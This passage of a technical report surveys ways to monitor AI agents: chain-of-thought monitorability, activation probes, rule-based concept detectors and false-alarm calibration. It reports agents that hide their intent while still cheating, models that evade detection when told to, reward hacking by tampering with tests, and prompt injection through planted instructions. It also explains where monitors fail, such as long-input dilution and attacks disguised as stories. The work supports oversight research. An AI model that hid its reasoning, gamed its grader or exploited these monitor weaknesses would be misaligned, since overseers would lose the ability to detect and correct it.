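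The results on controllability changed even more. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Long reasoning is harder to control, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's. Reinforcement learning reduced control in the earlier study, but Astra's control increased during that training, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. Astra sometimes avoided detection when instructed to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task requires within unrelated text.

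OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had both models redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Some of that difference could be due to Astra's less revealing reasoning if the monitor in this test read the reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does. OpenAI now runs a monitor of this kind whenever Astra is used with tools, both inside the company and by customers, so white-box semantic monitoring of agents is no longer confined to experiments.

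The worry that future models might not reason in text has also become more concrete. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before producing a word. OpenAI is confident that the design didn't cause the rise in controllability. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

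### Why graders should not score the reasoning

OpenAI says it keeps the reasoning away from the automated graders that set rewards during reinforcement learning. A grader that penalised plans to cheat could teach an agent to hide them. Suppose a coding agent can earn a reward by tampering with the tests that check its program. If the grader penalises reasoning that mentions the tampering, the agent can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by tampering without writing about it. Unmentioned tampering still earns the reward for passing the tests, so training can make it more common.

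*CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 findings, describes an experiment in which the reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on the agent's reasoning. Light training with this reward produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. With too much of it, the agents hid their intent and still cheated at a significant rate. This is hard to notice because an honest agent's reasoning can look just as clean as that of an agent that has learned to hide its intent. The paper therefore recommends giving up the short-term improvement so that the reasoning stays informative.

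Companies have found this rule difficult to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it found no clear loss of monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review published by Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of error.

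Avoiding direct grading of the reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning, yet monitorability still fell. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. In its 2025 study, OpenAI noted that length limits give a model an incentive to write less, and that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward.

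OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. The newsletter thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the company's safeguards would be detectable.

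## Reading the agent's internal activations

A model computes activations whether or not it writes any reasoning. A monitor can still access them if the invoice agent writes no reasoning between reading the planted line in event 5 and opening the supplier list in event 6. The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in an activation vector by learned weights and adds the results.

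### Building a linear probe

Suppose an operator wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The operator collects example texts and labels each one 1 if it contains such a request and 0 if it doesn't. The model then processes each text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. The operator saves the vectors from one layer, often near the middle. In Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, each vector contains 3,584 numbers.

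If xⱼ is the vector for token j and w is the list of weights, the token's score is

sⱼ = w · xⱼ = w₁xⱼ₁ + w₂xⱼ₂ + …

A basic probe averages the scores of all n tokens and turns the average into a probability:

s̄ = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s̄ + b)),

where b is a constant that shifts every score up or down. Take a text with a single token and a vector of only three numbers, (1.5, 0.2, −0.4). With weights of (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 3 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 2.6. If b is −1, the probability is 0.83.

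Training adjusts the weights and b to reduce the probe's loss, which is −ln p for a text labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a text labelled 0. In the example, the loss is 0.18 if the text asks for help with an attack and 1.78 if it is harmless, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a correct answer. Training doesn't change the model itself. Each text has only one label, so the labels don't show which tokens made a text harmful.

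### Combining the token scores

Averaging works well on short texts, but over a long run it can dilute the high scores of a harmful step. Suppose the tool call in event 8 has 20 tokens that each score 6, and every ordinary token scores −0.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Run | Average | Highest token | Highest average over 10 tokens in a row |
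|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 100 tokens | 0.80 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmful, 10,000 tokens | −0.49 | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless, 10,000 tokens, with one stray token at 4 | −0.50 | 4 | −0.05 |

The average detects the leak in the shorter run but misses the one in the longer run, where the 20 harmful tokens barely raise the average. The highest token score detects both leaks, but it also flags the harmless run because of one stray token. The 10-token window classifies all three runs correctly, because one stray token can't outweigh its nine neighbours.

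The highest token also becomes less reliable as a run gets longer. If each harmless token has a probability q of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a run of n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in 100,000, the chance is 0.1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 and almost 100% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the rise would be slower in practice, but a stray high score is still more likely in a longer run. Windows are also affected, but less so, because they need several high scores close together.

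### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports both problems. Its probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made these long prompts by placing a request before, after or among the contents of several code repositories.

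Besides the plain average, they tried these designs:

- **Moving average:** each new token counts for half of a running score, and the probe takes the highest value that the running score reaches.
- **Attention:** a small neural network processes each token's vector, and the probe learns how much weight each token should have in the average.
- **MultiMax:** the probe computes several different scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score over the whole prompt and adds the maxima together.
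- **Rolling windows:** the probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.
- **Automated search:** AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, generated about 2,500 designs. Two that the team selected resembled MultiMax.

The table gives the results for eight monitors. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

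| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 21.9% |
| Rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
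| Late design from the automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack, and learned weights helped surprisingly little. If an attention probe gives a harmful token 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, twenty harmful tokens have a combined weight of 60,000. That far exceeds the weight of 80 ordinary tokens, but it is only about 6% of the total in a prompt with 900,000 of them. The paper's description of the attention probe attributes false alarms to long inputs, but in the results the probe raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 88% of the attacks.

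When the same attention probe used a maximum instead, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. It also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rate on multi-turn attacks is not impressive. The moving average had a similar weakness, probably because a single high-scoring token can raise the running score so much.

Rolling windows kept both kinds of error low on long prompts without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. The choice of design also mattered far more than the random starting point for training. The team trained each design from 100 starting points, and picking the best one on validation data usually made only a small difference. However, the test couldn't distinguish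 the best designs from one another.

No probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. The paper says in one passage that a probe beat all the language models, but its results contradict this. The probes beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 55% of the long attacks, so a judge can have trouble with long inputs too. A probe's main advantage is that it costs over 10,000 times less to run than a large judge, which makes it a natural first stage in a cascade.

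Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote cyberattack requests as parts of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them and the Flash judge missed 21%. The researchers say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products. The tests covered only users' inputs, but long inputs are surely a problem for agents too, because an agent's prompt grows with every tool result, and the planted line in event 5 would be a tiny part of it.

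### Rules over concepts and features

A single probe gives a score but no reason for it. GAVEL, the system from the first section that applies logical rules to concepts, reports which concepts caused each alarm and the tokens where they appeared.

To train the concept detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues used about 300 short texts for each of the 23 concepts. A text for "making threats", for instance, might warn the reader to pay or regret it. They told the model to think about the concept while revising the text, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This produced a clearer signal than having the model read the text. Using groups of five tokens, a small recurrent network learned to estimate the probability that each concept was present.

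The rules combine these concepts with "and" and "or". One rule detects scams that impersonate a tax authority:

threatening AND taxation.

Neither a discussion of tax returns nor a threat about something else triggers this rule. The rule for online-shopping scams requires personal information, payment tools and at least one of seven instructions to the victim, such as to buy something, click a link or transfer money.

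Breaking a harm into concepts helped most when the harmful and harmless dialogues shared a subject. For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on activations from whole categories of misuse. It flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Averaged over nine categories, the false-positive rates were closer, at about 7% for the classifier and nearly zero for GAVEL. A classifier trained on phishing dialogues can learn to recognise the subject of phishing, whereas GAVEL's rule detects particular things the model is doing.

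GAVEL was also more robust than a model judge when an attacker padded the dialogue with harmless chat. Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and told it what to look for in each category. It did as well as GAVEL on plain dialogues, but with padding its detection rate fell to 12% on conversations that encourage delusions, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current judge might do much better. GPT-4.1 wrote both the concept examples and the test dialogues, which may also have made GAVEL's task easier.

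The 8.8% false-alarm rate on everyday chat is harder to dismiss. In most of the tests, a concept that appeared once counted as present for the whole conversation. This amounts to taking a maximum over the conversation, so a long conversation can accumulate unrelated concepts until they trigger a rule. A shorter window would reduce this problem but could miss a scam that builds up slowly.

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, made the rules smaller still. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert an activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Many features match a recognisable idea, such as an offer or a personal name. GateWatch turns each feature into a yes-or-no value by checking whether it exceeds a threshold, and combines the values over a text in three ways:

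- LAST is true if the feature is active at the final token.
- ANY is true if it is active anywhere.
- COUNT2 is true if it is active at least twice.

With 16,000 features in each of 42 layers, there are about two million of these values. GateWatch ranks them by how differently they behave in the two classes. For a value v and a label y, the rank depends on

r = |P(v = 1 given y = 1) − P(v = 1 given y = 0)|.

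A value that is true for 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages scores 0.6. GateWatch keeps the highest-scoring values and builds a small circuit of logic gates from them. It can build the circuit by simplifying a trained classifier with chip-design software, searching through logical formulas, or training a network of gates.

In the paper's illustration, a spam probe flags "Get your free prize" because it contains an offer and doesn't end with a name, but passes "Thanks, John". Another probe uses two features joined by "or" to decide whether a support ticket belongs to IT or human resources. It beat a probe with access to all 16,000 features of one layer by more than ten percentage points.

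These results came from 24 text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B:

| Probe | Mean accuracy | Features used | Readable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 83.84% | None | No |
| Probe on all features of one layer | 81.66% | 16,384 | No |
| GateWatch, at most five gates | 80.49% | 3.8 on average | Yes |

The GateWatch probes averaged 3.5 gates, and their accuracy is high for rules that a person can read in a few seconds. But the comparison favours them because they could use all layers and tokens, while the other probes used only the last token at layer 20. When GateWatch was also restricted to the last token at layer 20, it scored 74.02%, about 7.6 percentage points below the probe with 16,384 features.

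Spanioli and David gave the same few features to ordinary classifiers, which scored almost exactly the same as the circuits, so the logic gates didn't cause the loss of accuracy. The choice of features matters more, and ranking features one at a time can miss a pair that is informative only in combination.

GateWatch beat the probe with 16,384 features by 2.6 points on tasks that depend on which ideas a text contains, such as spotting spam, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on the relationship between statements, such as recognising a paraphrase. Deciding whether an agent's action serves the user's request looks more like the second kind of task, but Spanioli and David haven't tested GateWatch on running agents. The readable rules also depend on machine-written feature descriptions, which are sometimes vague or wrong.

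### What access to activations adds

People often hope that activations will reveal something the text hides. Gao gives a short proof that limits this hope. Let Y be the outcome that the monitor tries to predict, O everything the monitor can see, and A the activations. If a fixed model computes A entirely from O, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Someone who already knows O learns nothing more about Y from A, because any rule applied to the activations is also a rule applied to the text, one that runs the text through the model first.

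This limit applies to the information available, not to how much of it a real monitor can extract. An alphabetical list of names contains no more information than the same names in random order, but it is easier to search. After event 5, the text so far and the model's weights determine how likely the agent is to obey the planted line. A text monitor has to predict the agent's response from the text, while the activations already contain part of the computation that produces it.

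The limit also applies only if the monitor receives everything the model received. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive tool results, and Storf and colleagues' monitors don't receive the written reasoning. These monitors could get new information from activations, but they could also get it from the missing text.

Gao measured the practical benefit in four settings by training one monitor on the visible text, one on activations and one on both. The text monitor in the first setting used only word patterns. In the other three it also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs:

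| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

The figures for planted instructions are lower than the 0.92 in the first section because Gao used the last token's activations here instead of an average, and gave each case its highest score over ten attempts.

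Monitoring activations along with text clearly helped on the chat tasks. At thresholds fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, recall rose from 38% to 64% on high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% on refusals. Adding activations brought no clear improvement on the agent tasks. With planted instructions and the same false-alarm allowance, the text monitor caught two of 38 harmful cases and the combined monitor caught one. This sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but it provides little evidence for one.

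*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from reading activations, with the aim of stopping agents that were going to fail. Ruan and colleagues ran three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe read the activations at the last token of the agent's action and estimated the chance of failure. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the monitor ended the run. They tuned the thresholds jointly so that about 95% of the runs that would have succeeded could still finish.

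They compared the probe with a monitor that used only a few features of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of its output, its average confidence in the words it generated and the number of earlier error messages. The next table shows the share of generated tokens that each monitor saved in the two settings where the two differed most.

| Setting | Activation probe | Behaviour features |
|---|---|---|
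| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 41.6% | 9.9% |
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% | 24.8% |

The probe's main advantage was that it gave useful predictions earlier. The behaviour features were barely better than guessing in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth, after more than a third of the runs had finished. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 in the first round. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. Adding the behaviour features to the probe did not improve it further.

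These results are consistent with Gao's proof, because the behaviour monitor didn't read the text of the run. PrefixGuard, which reads the text of calls and results, would have been a stronger comparison. Ruan and colleagues also recovered the activations by running saved transcripts back through the model, so all the information the probe used could be obtained from the text and the model's weights.

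Like PrefixGuard, the probe predicts task failure rather than harm, so it would have no reason to stop the invoice run.

### Are the original activations special?

If the text and the weights are enough to reconstruct the activations, a monitor might do nearly as well with activations from a slightly different version of the same conversation as with the originals. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models.

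In the main task, a model reads an online anecdote, decides whether the writer was in the wrong and gives a one-word answer without written reasoning. The user also hints at a preferred answer. Oldfield and colleagues ran each question with and without the hint, then kept the cases where the model's answer matched the hint. The monitor must determine whether the model would have answered differently without it.

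Their monitor is more powerful than a linear probe. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and switches them on only after the conversation has ended. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the hint's influence, and can use the internal states it stored while processing the conversation.

The researchers trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on three altered versions. Each monitor had to predict what happened in the original.

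| What the monitor could draw on | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Internal states from the original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| States from the same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| States from the same text packed into one message | 0.95–0.97 |
| States from a paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the model's confidence in its original answer | 0.92–0.96 |

The original states did best every time, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Keeping the exact wording mattered more than keeping the exact computation, since the paraphrased version lost much more accuracy than the two that kept the text word for word. The "original" states were themselves produced by replaying the saved text, which worked almost as well as capturing them live.

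The original states helped more in difficult cases. For some anecdotes, a light paraphrase changed the answer the model gave when it had no hint. Every monitor did worse on these, but the one with the original states did best, often by a comparatively large margin. The model's confidence, which looked like a strong predictor overall, was much less reliable here, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other anecdotes. Such cases could matter for safety, because an agent whose behaviour depends on small differences in wording is hard to predict from the text.

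Oldfield and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent that retrieves a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. In the injected version, the tool result contains an instruction to accept the change. The original states again performed better on average, but this agent makes only one tool call and one decision, so the test differs greatly from a run with hundreds of calls.

Every trained monitor in these experiments used the same model's internal states, and only the version of the conversation changed, so the results don't show that text alone is enough. They suggest that an operator with access to the weights could save only the text of a run and reconstruct the activations later if something looks suspicious. An outside party who can only send prompts to the model can't do this.

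### When deployment differs from training

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. If that difference doesn't hold in real use, the probe can fail even though the model's activations still contain the relevant information. The Gemini attention probe failed this way on long attacks, and adding long examples to its training data fixed it.

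GAVEL's concept examples were all in English, but when Rozenfeld and colleagues tested four categories in Spanish and Mandarin, detection rates stayed between 86% and 98%. A change in ordinary traffic caused more trouble. The false-alarm rate on everyday chat was 11 times the 0.8% rate on another public dataset.

Fine-tuning the model poses a different problem because it changes the activations. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a grader scores its work. They fine-tuned three small models on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking, and trained a monitor to tell the two versions apart. They then tested the monitor on models not used to train it, whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking.

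The monitor averaged its scores over all tokens and several layers. On direct answers from these mixed models, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. That is encouraging for an operator who fine-tunes a model regularly. However, the training and test models all learned reward hacking from the same dataset, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of cheating. The training labels also recorded which version wrote each text rather than whether the text contained reward hacking, so the monitor may have partly learned differences in style.

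The signal's timing also varied between models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the monitor's scores were highest near the start for Llama and then fell, but rose towards the end for Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues found the same patterns in reasoning of different lengths. An operator who watched only the opening tokens, based on Llama's results, would miss the later rise in Qwen's scores.

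For the early-stopping probe, Ruan and colleagues recommend collecting new labelled data and refitting both the probe and its thresholds whenever the tasks change. An operator might also need to choose another layer. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks from the same benchmark, even though the model stayed the same.

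## How scores become alarms, and how many are false

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, almost all of a monitor's alarms may be false if harm is rare enough.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with 80% recall flags 8 of the harmful runs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are for harmful runs.

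| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

The last column is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of only 1%.

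The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the idea to programs that search computer records for break-ins. Axelsson's example is a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only 2% are real. Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000, though the best came close.

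Axelsson assumed that a security officer could cope if half of all alarms were false, but knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would already have stopped trusting the alarms at that rate.

Hyrax, a software vendor, reports a test by Anthropic in which people reviewing a coding agent's commands blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were answering permission prompts rather than alarms, but people reviewing alarms that are 99% false would be in much the same position.

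### False alarms over a whole task

The example above counts each run once. Many monitors check a run at every tool call, and their published false-positive rates may be rates per check. If each check on a harmless run has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for stray tokens in a probe. Gao works it out for a rate of 5% per check:

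| Checks in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm during a ten-check task at 5%, an operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code is slightly below that rate, having blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. But over 100 independent checks, a 0.4% rate gives a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block.

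Real checks are rarely independent. Gao notes that the false-alarm rate for the whole task can lie anywhere between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if the same harmless tasks raise an alarm at every check, and np if no harmless task raises more than one. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. The operator therefore has to measure the rate directly, by counting the harmless tasks that raise at least one alarm. Recall also has to be measured over the whole task, because repeated checks give the monitor more chances to catch a harmful run.

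It isn't always obvious what counts as one task. If an agent fails at a job and tries again four times, the monitor can raise a false alarm in any of the five runs, but the user asked for only one job. An operator who wants to know how often false alarms interrupt jobs should count all five runs as one task.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, an operator can collect harmless tasks, record the monitor's highest score during each one, and count how many of those scores a given threshold would flag. Using the highest score accounts for repeated checks within a task, whether or not the checks are independent.

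Setting the threshold so that exactly 5% of the collected harmless cases exceed it does not guarantee that the true false-positive rate stays within a 5% limit. The sample's scores may happen to run a little lower than those of harmless cases in general, which makes the threshold too low. Tong, Feng and Li set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), and the true false-positive rate was above 5% in about half of them.

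A safer method leaves a margin. Let t* be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed, including future ones. Nobody knows t*, but any threshold at or above it respects the limit. Suppose the operator has m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, which is the strictest choice the sample allows. The threshold is too low only if all m cases scored below t*. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so

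P(threshold too low) = 0.95ᵐ.

To be 95% confident in the threshold, the operator needs this probability to be at most 0.05:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which means m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The operator therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. In general, for a limit α and an accepted risk of error δ, the minimum is ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up. At 95% confidence, it grows quickly as the limit falls:

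| Limit on false alarms | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

(Tong and colleagues' paper gives 45 for the 10% limit, but 45 is the figure for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.)

The company with 100,000 runs a day could collect 30,000 of them in a little over seven hours, but about three of those would be harmful. If the monitor works well, those three will have some of the highest scores, and an operator who assumed they were harmless would set the threshold too high to catch similar runs. Someone therefore has to inspect the top-scoring runs before the operator sets the threshold.

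With only 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, and a single odd case can push it above most of the harmful runs. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. If the operator uses the r-th highest score instead, the threshold is too low only when fewer than r of the m cases exceed t*. The probability of that is

P(threshold too low) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1,

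where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. With 100 cases and a 5% limit, the second-highest score passes, with a 3.7% risk of error, and the third-highest doesn't. The obvious method would have used the sixth-highest.

The monitor must then raise an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. If a model judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives one of the 59 harmless cases a 10, the threshold is 10, and the judge can never raise an alarm. Averaging several attempts makes this less likely.

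The cases must also be independent. Ten tool calls from one run, or ten attempts at one task, are too similar to count as ten cases.

An operator with fewer cases can use a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the method above with one that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average, over all the samples the operator might have drawn. By the paper's formula, 19 harmless cases are enough for a 5% limit. The threshold set from any particular sample may still produce a false-positive rate above the limit.

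Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on step-by-step maths solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Both kept false alarms within their limits and raised alarms earlier than a more complicated method that models the scores separately at each step. But a well-chosen threshold can't make up for weak scores. Recall was close to 100% when the scores came from a classifier trained on the same kind of data, but below 80% when they came from Llama Guard. The tests didn't cover the actions of agents.

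### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao used certified thresholds to test whether activation monitors with a high AUROC also give useful alarms. The audit covered two single-request benchmarks and two agent benchmarks. The agent benchmarks were AgentDojo, with its planted instructions, and ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates a customer-management program through a web browser. The next table gives the results for monitors that read only activations. "Harmless" here means the predicted event didn't happen.

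| Predicted event | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms | Recall | 10% limit: false alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes message | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusal of a request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction (last token) | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Agent obeys a planted instruction (average of all tokens) | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
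| Web agent fails its task | 23 | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

The web-agent monitor has a respectable AUROC but no usable threshold. Gao's procedure needs 29 harmless calibration cases to enforce a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, but the monitor has only 23, so the procedure raises no alarms. The resulting false-positive rate is zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success.

The AgentDojo monitor that missed all 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit caught only four at the 10% limit, despite an AUROC of 0.922. It raised no false alarms at either limit, so its thresholds were stricter than the test cases required. Comparing its AUROC with its recall is a little unfair, because the AUROC is calculated on single attempts and the recall on groups of ten. Gao therefore leaves this monitor out of the chart that plots the two measures against each other.

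The groups of ten arise because the agent attempted each AgentDojo case ten times. A case counted as harmful if the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once, and as harmless if the agent ignored it at least once, so 31 cases counted as both. If any safe attempt raised a false alarm, the whole case counted as a false alarm. This way of counting suits a system that retries its tasks, but most agents run a task once.

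The results looked better when Gao recalculated them with one attempt per case and new thresholds. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor's recall rose from 5% to 36%. At the 10% limit, its false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 8.8%. These figures are rough because the recalculation used only 34 harmless cases and 14 harmful ones.

The AgentDojo thresholds that exceeded their 10% limit on false alarms probably did so because the test included new user tasks. Chance alone doesn't explain the excess. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of a false-alarm rate as high as the activation monitor's 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. Reading activations can't be the cause either, since the text monitor's rate was even higher, at 20.0%.

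A low average false-alarm rate can also mask a high rate on one kind of task. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks that used Slack, the workplace messaging service. All the attacks the monitors caught at that limit were also in the Slack tasks.

The audit did find useful monitors for single requests. No monitor reached 80% recall at both limits, but Gao chose that target, and many operators would be glad to have a monitor that catches 72% of cases with 2% false alarms.

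Gao also tried training the refusal monitor to do well at low false-positive rates rather than across the whole range. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. An operator who chose between the two versions by AUROC would therefore have picked the one that did worse at that limit. The test was exploratory and used data Gao had already examined. A version trained for the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%.

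The AgentDojo results come from one small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, one of its layers and one style of attack, so a stronger agent, another layer or a different attack might give a quite different result. The test also had only 38 harmful cases, two short of Gao's planned minimum of 40, but that matters less. The monitor caught none of the 38, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall still lies below about 9%.

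### How rules, judges and probes go wrong

A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time the same pattern appears, so its false alarms are concentrated in a few tasks, such as those that involve an email to the company's accountant. The formula for independent checks therefore overstates how many tasks will have a false alarm. These false alarms are also easy to fix, since one exception for the accountant removes them all.

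A rule keeps missing the same cases until somebody widens it. Axelsson notes that a more general pattern catches more variations of an attack but raises more false alarms. In a large evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, most of the detectors looked for fixed patterns, and detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

A model judge may give different verdicts on the same input. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran five judges three times on the same agent traces and policy, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of verdicts differed, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, was 6.3%. Consistency was similar in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where three judges each returned the same safety verdict in all three runs on 94.0% to 98.8% of 84 cases. This variation makes a judge's repeated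 checks more nearly independent than a rule's, so false alarms accumulate faster over a long task. An agent that repeats a blocked call might also get a different verdict.

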